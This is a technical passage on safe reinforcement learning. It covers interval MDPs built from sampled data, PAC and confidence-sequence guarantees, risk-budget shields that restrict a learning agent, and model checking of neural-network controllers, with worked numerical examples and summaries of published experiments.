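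## Estimating the ranges from recorded runs

An engineer usually gets the ranges in an interval MDP from a record of earlier runs. Each time the robot took the short cut, the record shows whether it reached the goal, entered the hazard or stayed at the junction. The engineer counts these outcomes and uses statistical bounds to compute a range for every transition probability. The resulting interval MDP contains the true environment with a stated probability, such as 99%.

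### From counts to ranges

Suppose that a robot has tried the same action in the same state N = 1,000 times, and that 210 of the attempts led to a particular next state. The observed frequency is 0.21. By Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, the frequency of independent samples differs from the true probability by more than

√( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )

with probability at most γ. For γ = 0.01 this half-width is √(5.30/2,000), or about 0.05, so the range is 0.16 to 0.26. The error rate γ refers to bad luck in collecting the data. If many engineers each drew their own 1,000 samples, at most about one in a hundred would get a range that misses the true probability.

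A model has many transitions, and the guarantee holds only if all their ranges are right. If each of 100 ranges can fail with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one fails could be close to 1. The usual remedy is to divide the allowed error rate among the ranges. Each range gets γ = 0.01/100 = 0.0001, and the chance of any failure is then at most the sum, 0.01. The half-width grows to √(ln(20,000)/2,000), or about 0.07. It grows slowly with the number of transitions because γ appears inside a logarithm, and even with a million transitions it would be only 0.10. Halving the width, however, takes four times as many samples.

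The short cut has three transitions, which share an error rate of 0.01 in the table below. In every row, the observed frequencies are 0.7 for the goal, 0.1 for the hazard and 0.2 for staying put.

| Attempts | Half-width | Guaranteed success of the short cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 320 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.804 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.853 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.868 |

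After about 890 attempts, the half-width falls below 0.06, the point at which the short cut becomes a better robust choice than the detour.

### Why the guarantee covers the computed value

If every range contains its true probability, the true environment is one of the MDPs that nature can choose. The worst of these MDPs can't be better for the agent than the true one, so the worst-case value is a lower bound on the policy's real success probability. The bound can fail only if some range doesn't contain its true probability, which happens with probability at most γ. This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. "Probably" refers to the error rate γ, and "approximately" to the gap between the worst-case and best-case values.

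Computing the value from the ranges involves no further statistics, so the same 1% chance of error covers every policy and every requirement. The engineer can train a policy on the recorded data, compare it with a hundred others and check each against several formulas without widening the ranges. An engineer who instead tested a hundred policies in separate simulations and picked the one with the best score would have to correct for the hundred comparisons.

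Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives wider intervals than necessary, because it always allows for the largest possible sampling error, which occurs at a probability of 1/2. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact distribution of the count instead. For 210 of 1,000 samples, it reduces the half-width from 0.05 to about 0.034. The gain is much greater for rare events. If a hazard has never occurred, showing with 99% confidence that its probability is below 0.001 takes about 2.65 million attempts with Hoeffding's inequality, but about 5,300 with Clopper–Pearson. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) criticised the statistical methods in leading algorithms as "quite naive" for this kind of reason.

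### Robust anytime learning

An engineer who can still collect data doesn't need to decide in advance how much is enough. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, combined sampling and model checking in a loop that the user can stop at any time:

1. Start with a range from 0.0001 to 0.9999 for every uncertain transition.
2. Solve the interval MDP to get a robust policy and its worst-case value. Stop if the value is good enough.
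3. Otherwise, collect more runs from the real environment.
4. Update the ranges with the new counts and return to step 2.

The method assumes that the user knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It collects data with an optimistic policy, which is the best policy if the most favourable probabilities in the ranges are true. This policy tries actions that might be good, so it gathers more data where the data could change the decision. Each round of sampling ends when the number of visits to some state-action pair, or the count for some transition, has doubled. The method returns the pessimistic policy, not the optimistic one it used to collect data.

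The paper offers two ways to update the ranges. One uses Hoeffding's inequality. The other, linearly updating intervals, comes from Bayesian statistics and treats each old bound as if it summarised n earlier samples. After N new samples, k of which took the transition in question,

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N).

If the new data lie outside the current range, the update uses a smaller n, so the range moves further towards the new data and may even widen. In the experiments, n started at 10 when the new data fell within the range and at 5 when they fell outside it.

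Suilen and colleagues tested both updates on six problems: a 10-by-10 grid with slippery squares and traps, a simplified aircraft encounter, a choice among 99 gambles, two versions of a betting game, and a chain of 30 states. In the chain, the best action moves the agent one state forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. With this action the agent needs about 69 steps on average to reach the end, but with another action, which moves forward with probability 0.5, it needs more than a billion. They compared the updates with a method that uses single estimates instead of ranges, and with UCRL2, an established reinforcement-learning algorithm that they adapted to return robust policies. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

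The method with linearly updating intervals was the first to find an optimal policy in all six problems, although the Hoeffding version did about equally well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, both versions chose wrong actions after about five runs and recovered by about run 100. UCRL2 made a similar mistake after about 1,000 runs and didn't recover until about run 100,000. Single estimates often overestimated how well the policy would do in the true environment, while the methods that used ranges usually underestimated it.

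In another test, the researchers swapped the chain's probabilities after 100 to 100,000 runs, so that the best action became the worst. For this test they capped n, which limits the weight of old data, and made the exploring agent depart from its optimistic policy 20% of the time. Only the linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the swap, and a lower cap made them adapt faster. The researchers left out the Hoeffding version because its guarantee is meaningless when the probabilities change.

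### Which update carries a guarantee

Linearly updating intervals converge to the true probabilities if the environment stays fixed, and their lower bounds never reach zero. But as *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) notes, they are not guaranteed to contain the true probabilities after a finite number of samples. For example, if the range starts at 0.0001 to 0.9999 with n = 10 and an outcome occurs in 210 of 1,000 samples, the updated range is 0.208 to 0.218, ten times narrower than Hoeffding's. The observed frequency typically varies by about 0.013 between sets of 1,000 samples, so if the true probability is 0.21, a range computed this way contains it only about three times in ten. More data lowers that rate, because the width shrinks in proportion to 1/N while the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. The worst-case values were still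 mostly conservative in the experiments, probably because they are computed from the bad end of every range at once, while real estimation errors go in both directions.

Only the Hoeffding update can support a PAC guarantee, and the published version needs corrections. The paper's formula divides the half-width by the number of transitions, but it should divide the error rate instead. With 100 transitions and 1,000 samples, the printed formula gives ±0.0005 instead of ±0.07. The paper also centres its ranges on estimates that include nine imaginary observations of every next state, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the plain frequency. This matters little after thousands of samples, but it can matter early on. For example, if an action has three possible next states and leads to one of them with probability 0.99, the estimate for that state after 30 samples is at most 39/57, or 0.68,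 so a range with a half-width of 0.30 always misses the true value. Finally, the loop checks its result repeatedly with ranges that are valid for only one check.

### Statistical model checking for unknown MDPs

Estimating the value of one fixed policy by simulation is easy if every run ends, but bounding the best value over all policies is harder when runs can go on forever. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gave the first practical algorithm with a PAC guarantee for this problem in MDPs, and the first with such a guarantee, practical or not, for stochastic games.

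Their algorithm builds a partial model from the observed transitions and computes a lower bound on each transition's probability. These lower bounds add up to less than one. The algorithm gets a lower bound on the value by treating the missing probability as certain failure, and an upper bound by treating it as certain success. In the paper's example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, and five attempts produce one success and four failures. With an error rate of 0.1, the half-width of the confidence interval is 0.48, so the dead end has a probability of at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the chance of success is at most 0.68. An earlier algorithm would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update on the same example.

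The algorithm also divides the error rate γ among successive checks. The first check gets half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the total never exceeds γ however many checks there are.

Ashok and colleagues ran the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems. Given the number of possible next states for each action, the algorithm brought the gap between the lower and upper bounds below 0.01 on 15 problems and just under 0.1 on the other. Given only a lower bound on the smallest transition probability, it brought the gap below 0.1 on six problems, and the bounds were uninformative on five. Later researchers found that the original code did not divide the error rate properly, so the reported gaps may be too small.

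### Checking again as data arrive

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, who found this bug, also found a more general mistake in methods that alternate between sampling and solving (*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). Most of these methods, including robust anytime learning, use the full error rate at every check, which invalidates their correctness proofs. Of the published methods the researchers knew, only that of Ashok and colleagues avoids the mistake.

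A range with a 1% error rate is reliable if the engineer fixes the number of samples in advance. If she instead checks after every 100 samples, each check can err, and ten checks can raise the total error rate to as much as 10%. She also stops when the result looks good, so she is more likely to stop when the data are misleading. Kueffner and colleagues proved that, for all the usual kinds of range and small enough error rates, some true probabilities will, with probability 1, fall outside the range at some point if sampling continues forever.

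How much this matters in practice depends on the statistical method. Hoeffding's ranges are so wide that the researchers found no case in which a tool using them reliably fails. For a true probability of 0.7 and an error rate of 1%, the theory guarantees failures only over sample sizes with more than 200 digits. Clopper–Pearson intervals are tighter, and earlier statistical work had shown that an engineer who samples until such an interval is narrow enough can exceed the stated error rate.

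Sharing the error rate over the checks, as Ashok and colleagues do, is correct but can leave the ranges wider than necessary. If the engineer checks after every 100 samples and halves the error rate each time, the half-width never falls below 0.059, no matter how much data she collects. If she instead makes the error rate for the i-th check proportional to 1/i², the half-width shrinks to zero as she collects more data.

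A confidence sequence is a better solution. It gives a range after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − γ all of these ranges contain the true value. The engineer can therefore check the ranges as often as she likes and stop at any time.

One way to construct a range is to test each possible value q of a transition's probability with an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every sample at odds that would be fair if q were true, using a forecast based on the earlier samples. If q is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.3, the money grows by a factor of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 when the transition occurs and shrinks by a factor of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 when it doesn't. If q is the true probability, the gambler has no advantage, and the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. If q is wrong, the forecasts eventually become more accurate than q, and the money grows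 without limit. After each sample, the range contains every q for which the gambler has never reached 100 units.

If an outcome occurs in 210 of 1,000 samples, a sequence of this kind gives a range of about 0.16 to 0.26, provided its forecasts start from a probability of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, the older method, gives the same range for a single check, so in this case allowing checks at any time does not widen the range.

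Kueffner and colleagues also applied the idea directly to the average value one step ahead, which value iteration needs, without first estimating each probability. On standard benchmarks, this variant needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model. A corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' algorithm needed 50 times as many.

### Requirements without a deadline

No number of samples can settle some questions about behaviour that goes on forever, because the answer can depend on whether a transition is impossible or only very unlikely. For example, even if a robot has always stayed within one group of states so far, a transition out of that group might still be possible.

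Additional knowledge can solve the problem. The engineer may know which transitions are possible, for instance from the layout of a building, or she may know a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. The chance of missing an exit in n attempts is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. If p_min = 0.01, 688 attempts without an exit reduce this chance to at most 0.001. If p_min = 0.0001, about 69,000 attempts are needed.

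Kueffner and colleagues describe how to use p_min to find all the possible transitions first. Once the lower bounds for the next states already seen add up to more than 1 − p_min, there can't be another, because it would need a probability of at least p_min. The engineer can then estimate the ranges with the rest of the error rate, as if she had known the transitions from the start. Kueffner and colleagues consider p_min a fairly mild assumption because, for example, bounds on reaction rates in chemistry are usually known. It is harder to justify for rare faults whose causes are poorly understood.

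Even with such knowledge, the guarantee is weaker than what "PAC" often means in reinforcement-learning theory, where an algorithm must reach the desired precision after a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Suilen and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey that no algorithm can do this for requirements without a deadline. Statistical model checkers instead offer an "anytime" guarantee, meaning that the bounds are correct with the stated probability whenever the user stops, but may still be far apart.

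### Certifying success with probability 1

In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study a fixed policy that is supposed to reach its target with probability 1. To prove that it does, they look for a ranking supermartingale, which assigns each state a nonnegative rank. From every state outside the target, the expected rank must fall by at least some fixed positive amount in one step. Since the rank can't go below zero, this decrease can't continue forever, so the agent reaches the target with probability 1.

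Their first result is that no algorithm can produce such a certificate, or check a proposed one, with a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the error rate. In their counterexample, the agent may enter a state that it leaves for the target with probability ε on each attempt. Until it leaves, the samples look the same as they would if the state had no exit, and the expected wait of 1/ε steps can be arbitrarily long.

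Although the result rules out a sample budget fixed in advance, a positive answer is still possible after the runs have been recorded. If the set of states is finite and known, and the runs have revealed a path to the target from every state, then the policy reaches the target with probability 1, because it has another chance from whichever state it ends up in. The certificate also gives an upper bound on the expected time to the target.

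When p_min is known, Akshay and colleagues obtain the certificate by estimating the transition probabilities from samples and then computing the expected number of steps to the target from each state of the estimated model. These numbers serve as ranks, since in that model the expected rank falls by exactly one with each step. Let B be the largest rank, and let η be the sum of all the errors in the estimated probabilities. In the true environment, the expected rank still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step, so the certificate is valid if η is below 1/B.

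This condition is safe but often much too strict. Suppose a robot leaves a junction for the target with an estimated probability of 0.01 per attempt, so its rank there is 100. If the true probability is 0.005, the two transitions are each off by 0.005, η is 0.01, and 1 − Bη is 0, so the condition fails. But the expected rank still falls by 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 per attempt, and the certificate is valid.

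The number of samples that the theorem requires grows exponentially with the distance to the target. If the target is up to 10 steps away and p_min is 0.1, the total error must be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which no experiment could achieve. The paper leaves open whether a better method can avoid this growth. In its experiments, the certificate remained valid on all seven test models, although the condition failed on three of them. The experiments altered the probabilities of known models rather than estimating them from samples, so they test how well a certificate tolerates errors, but not how much data it takes to learn one.

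### Rare states, dependent samples and drift

The N in Hoeffding's formula is the number of times the agent has tried a particular action in a particular state. If only one run in a hundred passes through a junction, collecting 1,000 samples there takes 100,000 runs. If the agent has never tried an action, its range is 0 to 1. The guarantee remains correct in such cases, but it may be too weak to be useful.

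How much a wide range matters depends on the policy. If a policy enters a state with probability at most 0.001, whatever happens there can change its success probability by at most 0.001, so even a very wide range does little harm. Wide ranges are a problem when the policy often visits states that are rare in the data. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as the main limitation of learning from a fixed data set, since poor coverage can make a guarantee uninformative however simple the model is. Medical records are a typical example. If doctors chose a treatment 20 times in a given condition, its range has a half-width of 0.36 at an error rate of 1%, even before that error rate is divided among all the ranges. Ordering another thousand trials just to narrow the range would be unethical.

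The formulas also assume that samples of the same action in the same state are independent. This is true in an MDP, even for samples from the same run, but in a real environment it is true only if the state includes everything that affects the outcome. Suppose a robot tries the short cut 1,000 times over ten days. The floor is either wet or dry for a whole day, and this alone determines whether the robot slips. The data then contain only ten independent observations, so the correct half-width is 0.51 instead of 0.05. The engineer cannot detect this mistake from the counts alone. The engineer can add the condition of the floor to the state if the robot can observe it, or model it as an unknown parameter that many transitions share.

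Drift breaks the guarantee in a similar way. Suppose the hazard has a probability of 0.1 in the first 500 attempts and 0.3 in the next 500, because the robot's wheels have worn down. The pooled frequency is about 0.2 and the range is about 0.15 to 0.25, which contains neither the old probability nor the current one. Variation inside a range is harmless, because the worst-case value for reaching a goal holds even if the probabilities change at every step. But the data cannot rule out that a probability will move outside its range after the recording ends.

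If the engineer knows the machine well enough to bound the drift, she can widen the ranges to match. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to independent samples with different probabilities, where it bounds the distance between the observed frequency and the average probability. If the current probability is within 0.03 of that average, a half-width of 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 is enough. Without a bound on the drift, she can discard old data, as the capped version of linearly updating intervals does in effect, but the result then has no formal guarantee. Kueffner and colleagues leave extending confidence sequences to changing probabilities for future work.

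## Restricting a learning agent to actions that are safe in the worst case

An engineer can also use an interval MDP before there is a policy to check. An agent that learns by trial and error can wreck the robot, so a separate program called a shield limits what it may try. For each state, the shield determines which actions still allow the agent to meet a safety requirement, and the agent may choose only among those. The shield doesn't change the agent's rewards or learning algorithm.

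Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018 to enforce requirements that the agent must never violate. Where chance is involved, some risk is often unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a shield that blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest action available. Both methods need a model of everything that affects safety and treat that model as exact.

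### Risk that adds up over a run

A shield that checks each step separately can let risk accumulate. Suppose a robot's route crosses ten wet patches. Driving through a patch carries a 4% risk of a fall, and driving around it is slow but safe. The shield allows an action if the robot can take it and still avoid a fall with probability at least 0.95. It lets the robot drive through the first patch because the robot could drive around the other nine. It allows driving through each later patch for the same reason. A robot that drives through all ten falls with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%.

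Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured this effect on a simulated delivery drone with a limit of 0.2 on the probability of a crash. An agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. A shield that limited the added risk of each step allowed everything this agent chose, so the probability stayed at 0.24. A shield that allowed only the safest actions reduced it to 0, but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. A shield that used the history of the run kept the probability at 0.2 and allowed 66% of the choices.

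Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and allow every safe policy if its only inputs are the full history and the proposed action. In their example, a coin toss sends the robot to one of two rooms. In each room it can take a safe action or a rewarding one that always ends in the hazard. The limit on total risk is 0.5, so a policy is safe if it takes the risky action in at most one room. When the robot proposes the risky action in one room, the shield has no information about what the policy would do in the other. If the shield allows the action in both rooms, the total risk can reach 1. If it blocks the action in either room, it rules out a safe policy.

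The agent can overcome this obstacle by committing in advance to how it will divide the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to build a shield for models with known probabilities. Before the coin lands, the agent assigns each room a risk budget, and the average of the two budgets must not exceed 0.5. With budgets of 1 and 0, it may take the risky action in the first room only.

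### Risk budgets when the probabilities are unknown

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended risk budgets to environments whose probabilities are known only from samples. They use a simulator to sample every action in every state the same number of times. They then compute Clopper–Pearson ranges from the counts, with a total error rate of 5%. As before, the engineer must know either the possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities.

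The interval MDP needs to include only what affects safety. In the paper's version of Pacman, the agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost. The coins can form up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) patterns, but they do not affect whether the ghost catches the agent, so the model for the shield leaves them out and has 4,624 states.

Robust value iteration then computes the minimum risk of each state, which is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can guarantee in the worst case. The iteration may stop early if its values are upper bounds on the true minimum risks. If the minimum risk of the initial state exceeds the permitted limit, no shield exists.

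During a run, the agent always has a current budget, which at the start equals the limit. At each step it chooses an action, or a random mix of actions, and assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice under two conditions:

1. No next state receives a budget below its minimum risk.
2. The average of the new budgets, computed with the worst probabilities in the ranges, is at most the current budget.

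For the robot at the junction, the ranges used earlier give the short cut worst-case probabilities of 0.6 for reaching the goal, 0.2 for the hazard and 0.2 for staying put. The detour leads to the hazard with probability 0.2. The minimum risk is 0 at the goal, 1 in the hazard and 0.2 at the junction, where the detour is the safest choice. If the agent assigns a budget of w to staying at the junction, the worst-case average for the short cut is 0.2 + 0.2w, and w must be at least 0.2, the minimum risk there. Even if the short cut earns more reward, the agent can therefore take it only with a current budget of at least 0.24.

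| Limit on the risk | What the shield allows |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | No shield exists |
| 0.2 | The detour only |
| 0.22 | The short cut with probability 1/2 on the first attempt, otherwise the detour |
| 0.24 | The short cut once, then the detour |
| 0.25 | The short cut every time |

The budgets bound the risk of the whole run. On average, the budget cannot rise from one step to the next, whichever probabilities in the ranges are true, and the budget in the hazard is always 1. The probability of ending up in the hazard is therefore at most the initial budget. In the example with the wet patches, a robot with a total limit of 5% could drive through one patch, but might then have too little budget left to drive through another.

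The method covers requirements whose violation becomes apparent after finitely many steps, such as "never enter the hazard". It does not cover requirements like "eventually reach the goal". For longer requirements, the shield tracks progress with an automaton, as an ordinary model checker does.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows meets the requirement in the true environment. In the experiments, the ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. They also prove that an agent that has followed the shield so far always has an allowed choice left. The guarantee holds during and after training, but it applies to each episode separately. With a limit of 5%, an agent that trains for 10,000 episodes may violate the requirement in about 500 of them.

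If the minimum risks are exact, the shield is also as permissive as the ranges allow, meaning that for every policy that is safe under all permitted probabilities, the shield allows some policy with the same expected reward. This guarantee is consistent with the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues because here the shield also sees how the agent divides its budget. If the shield uses a simplified model, such as the one without coins, the guarantee also requires that the history of the simplified model determine the history of the full one.

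A final theorem compares the best policy under the shield with the best safe policy for the true environment. The difference shrinks to zero as the ranges narrow and the computed risks become exact, but the bound is too loose to be useful for a particular data set. For discounted rewards, the guaranteed loss, as a fraction of the whole range of conceivable returns, is at least the minimum over T of

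γᵀ + Tη / (κ + Tη),

where η is the largest error in any learned distribution and κ is the margin by which some policy meets the requirement in the worst case. With γ = 0.95, κ = 0.05 and an error of only η = 0.001, the theorem still permits a loss of 57%.

### Six test environments

The experiments use three environments, each in two versions. In media streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty. In the gridworld, it earns rewards by reaching coloured regions.

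| Environment | Safety requirement | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast connection at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | Keep a randomly changing danger level at or below 20 | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Gridworld | Never step on a bomb | 0.5 | 225 |
| Gridworld with medics | After any bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay one more step | 0.99 | 4,950 |
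| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | Never meet the ghost, although 10% of moves go astray | 0.5 | 4,624 |

The researchers compared the robust shield with two versions of the 2025 shield. One used the true probabilities, and the other used the observed frequencies as if they were exact. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair and repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

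Wherever the robust shield could be built, the agent met the required probability of staying safe. With few samples, it stayed well above the requirement but earned low rewards, because the shield blocked risks that the agent could have taken without violating the requirement. As the number of samples grew, its rewards approached those of the agent whose shield had the true probabilities. With the shield based on observed frequencies, the agent often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently missed the safety requirement, for example in Pacman.

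These tests are not very demanding. Four of the six requirements allow violations in up to half of runs. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy that avoids the ghost 90% of the time would complete all 15 without a violation about one time in five. The proof is therefore better evidence of safety than the measured rates. The models are also small, and Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small, discrete domains.

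The program used in the experiments also restricts the agent more than the theory does. The agent chooses the mix of actions, but a fixed rule divides the budget by adding the same margin to the minimum risk of every next state, up to a maximum of 1. This rule is safe, but it can reduce the agent's reward. In the example with two rooms, it gives each room a budget of 0.5, so the agent may take the risky action half the time in either room. If the action earns 10 in the first room and 1 in the second, the agent can expect a reward of 2.75, compared with 5 if the budgets were 1 and 0.

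### When the shield blocks exploration

A worst-case shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less strict. Suppose the robot has tried the short cut only 50 times, so each range extends 0.25 on either side of the estimates 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. One attempt at the short cut followed by the detour now has a worst-case risk of 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.39. If the limit is 0.2, the shield permits only the detour. If the estimates are correct, the short cut is safer, with a risk of 0.125, but the robot will never learn this because the shield blocks further attempts.

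Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this deadlock by drawing all the samples before they build the shield. In the gridworld, taking 20,000 samples of each of the five actions in each of 225 states requires 22.5 million trials, including many that end on a bomb. Those failures are harmless in a simulator, but the guarantee then holds for the simulator's probabilities, which may differ from those of the real environment. In slippery Pacman, too few samples at first left the ranges so wide that no shield could guarantee the required probability, so training could not start.

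The shield also stays fixed during training. The risk budget could in principle allow some exploration, though the paper does not pursue this idea. With a limit of 0.25 instead of 0.2, the robot with 50 recorded attempts could choose the short cut with a probability of about a quarter on its first attempt, and each trial would help narrow the ranges.

Without a simulator, the engineer may have only the records of an earlier policy. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) computed a worst-case shield from such records and restricted the new policy to the actions the shield allows. The shield helped most when data were scarce. On their version of Pacman, the worst 1% of results with the shield were better than the average without it, for every amount of data they tested. But the shield applies a threshold in each state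 and, by design, does not count the risks already taken, so it does not bound the risk of a whole run. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the actions that come closest.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tackled the deadlock. Their agent starts without data, and the program recomputes the ranges and the shield after every 1,000 episodes. They found that an agent that always obeys the shield eventually stops trying new actions once the shield has found one acceptable route. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick any action at random, which led to better routes in two of the five test environments. These steps have no protection, and an episode of 20 steps includes one on average.

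One environment rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, into which it can crash. The table shows the policies after training:

| Shield | Reward | Runs that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Learned, updated every 250 episodes | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| Learned, updated every 1,000 episodes | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Learned, updated every 2,000 episodes | 12.92 | 8.2% |

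Earlier and more frequent updates made the agent safer but less successful, probably because the first shield based on data confined it to the routes it had already learned. No update interval was best in all five environments.

Caution did not always make the final policy safer. In a simulated aircraft encounter, the worst-case shield kept the agent on the first fairly safe route it found, because unexplored alternatives had wider ranges and so looked riskier in the worst case. An optimistic shield, based on the best case, let the agent explore more.

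This shield also uses a threshold in each state, but it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1% of the runs were unsafe. With a lookahead of at least 100 steps, it took the safe road, and no runs were unsafe. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has no such cut-off, because its minimum risks cover the whole run.

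## Verifying neural-network controllers

After training, the engineer has a fixed policy and wants to know how likely it is to fail. A neural-network policy computes an action, or a probability for each action, from numbers such as positions and speeds, and a model checker can't read it directly. When the environment model has finitely many states, the engineer can query the network in each of them. When positions and speeds vary continuously, she can group the states into regions and bound the network's output over each region. When she has no model of the environment, she can learn a small one from interaction, along with a simplified copy of the policy.

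### Querying the network in every reachable state

COOL-MC, the tool used in the platelet and sepsis studies, queries the network only in states that the policy can reach and passes the resulting Markov chain to the model checker Storm. COOL-MC needs only the network's output in each state, so it works for networks of any type. The chain is exact for the given environment model.

Gross and three colleagues presented the tool in 2022. In one of their examples, an agent must reach a Frisbee on a frozen lake with holes in the ice. Each move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. After 100,000 training episodes, the agent fell into the water with probability 0.18 and reached the Frisbee with probability 0.82, the highest any policy can achieve on this lake.

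The table shows how model size affected the computation in some of their experiments:

| Problem | States in the MDP | States in the policy's chain | Time to build the chain | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s | Negligible |
| Taxi with limited fuel | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | Negligible |
| Atari James Bond | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 min | 0.3 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 min | 4 min |
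| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 65 min | 5 min |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 min | Failed |

The taxi's policy visits only 3% of the possible states, but fixing the policy removes hardly any states in the collision problem, where the agent must avoid two moving obstacles. On a 10-by-10 grid, the agent and the two obstacles can each be on any of 100 squares, which gives 100³ = 1,000,000 arrangements. The chain contains all of them because the network controls only the agent's moves.

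Fixing the policy reduced the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million. Storm could then check the chain on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, although it had run out of memory on the full MDP. The number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width, so a computer with eight times the memory could handle a grid only about 1.4 times as wide.

Some networks choose actions at random, taking action a in state s with probability π(a | s). The chance of moving from s to s′ is then Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), and the program has to follow every action with positive probability. Networks usually compute these probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so the chain can have as many states as the full model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends exact checking to such policies.

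Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applied the same construction to policies that run as quantum circuits, where measurements are random and the hardware adds noise. Bit flips and depolarizing noise consistently made the policies worse, while a small amount of amplitude damping, in which the circuit loses energy, sometimes improved them. These results apply to a real quantum computer only to the extent that its noise matches the modelled noise. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) extended COOL-MC to measure how much an attack on a policy changes its verified properties.

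COOL-MC can also handle imprecise sensors. If a taxi's fuel gauge doesn't distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10, the program allows every action that the network would take at any of these levels. The resulting model is an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and the lowest and highest probabilities computed from it bound the taxi's real performance.

### Grouping continuous states into regions

Treating several states as one also makes it possible to verify controllers with infinitely many states. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart. They assume the physics is known exactly, and the only randomness in their experiments is a fault that executes an action twice with probability 0.2. From one starting state, seven steps can produce at most 2⁷ = 128 runs, which a program could list. But the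 pendulum's angle and speed can start anywhere within a range, so there are infinitely many starting states.

Their method divides the starting states into boxes, each of which is a range of angles combined with a range of speeds. It processes each box as follows:

1. Bound the network's output over the whole box. If the bounds show that the network takes the same action everywhere in the box, go on to step 2. Otherwise cut the box in half and repeat this step for each half.
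2. Apply the physics to the whole box, once for a normal action and once for a doubled one. This gives two new boxes that contain every state the pendulum could reach.
3. Count a new box as a failure if it contains any failure state. Otherwise return to step 1, until the required number of steps is reached.

The result is an MDP whose states are boxes. The network has already fixed the controller's actions, so the MDP's choices are instead the parts into which step 1 cut a box, any of which could contain the true state. The model checker maximises the failure probability over these choices, which gives an upper bound on that probability for every starting state in the box.

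Bacci and Parker could check seven steps on both problems, whereas training episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. The pendulum's model had up to 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting risky starting boxes, and took about 50 minutes. The cart's model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes.

The bounds get looser with each step because boxes include states that can't occur. Suppose an object's position x and speed v both lie between 0 and 1, and its position after one step is x + v. The new position lies between 0 and 2, so the new box includes position 2 with speed 0, even though the object can reach position 2 only if its speed is 1. Regions with diagonal edges, such as octagons, can exclude this corner because they can also limit position minus speed to at most 1.

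### Bounding the network's action probabilities

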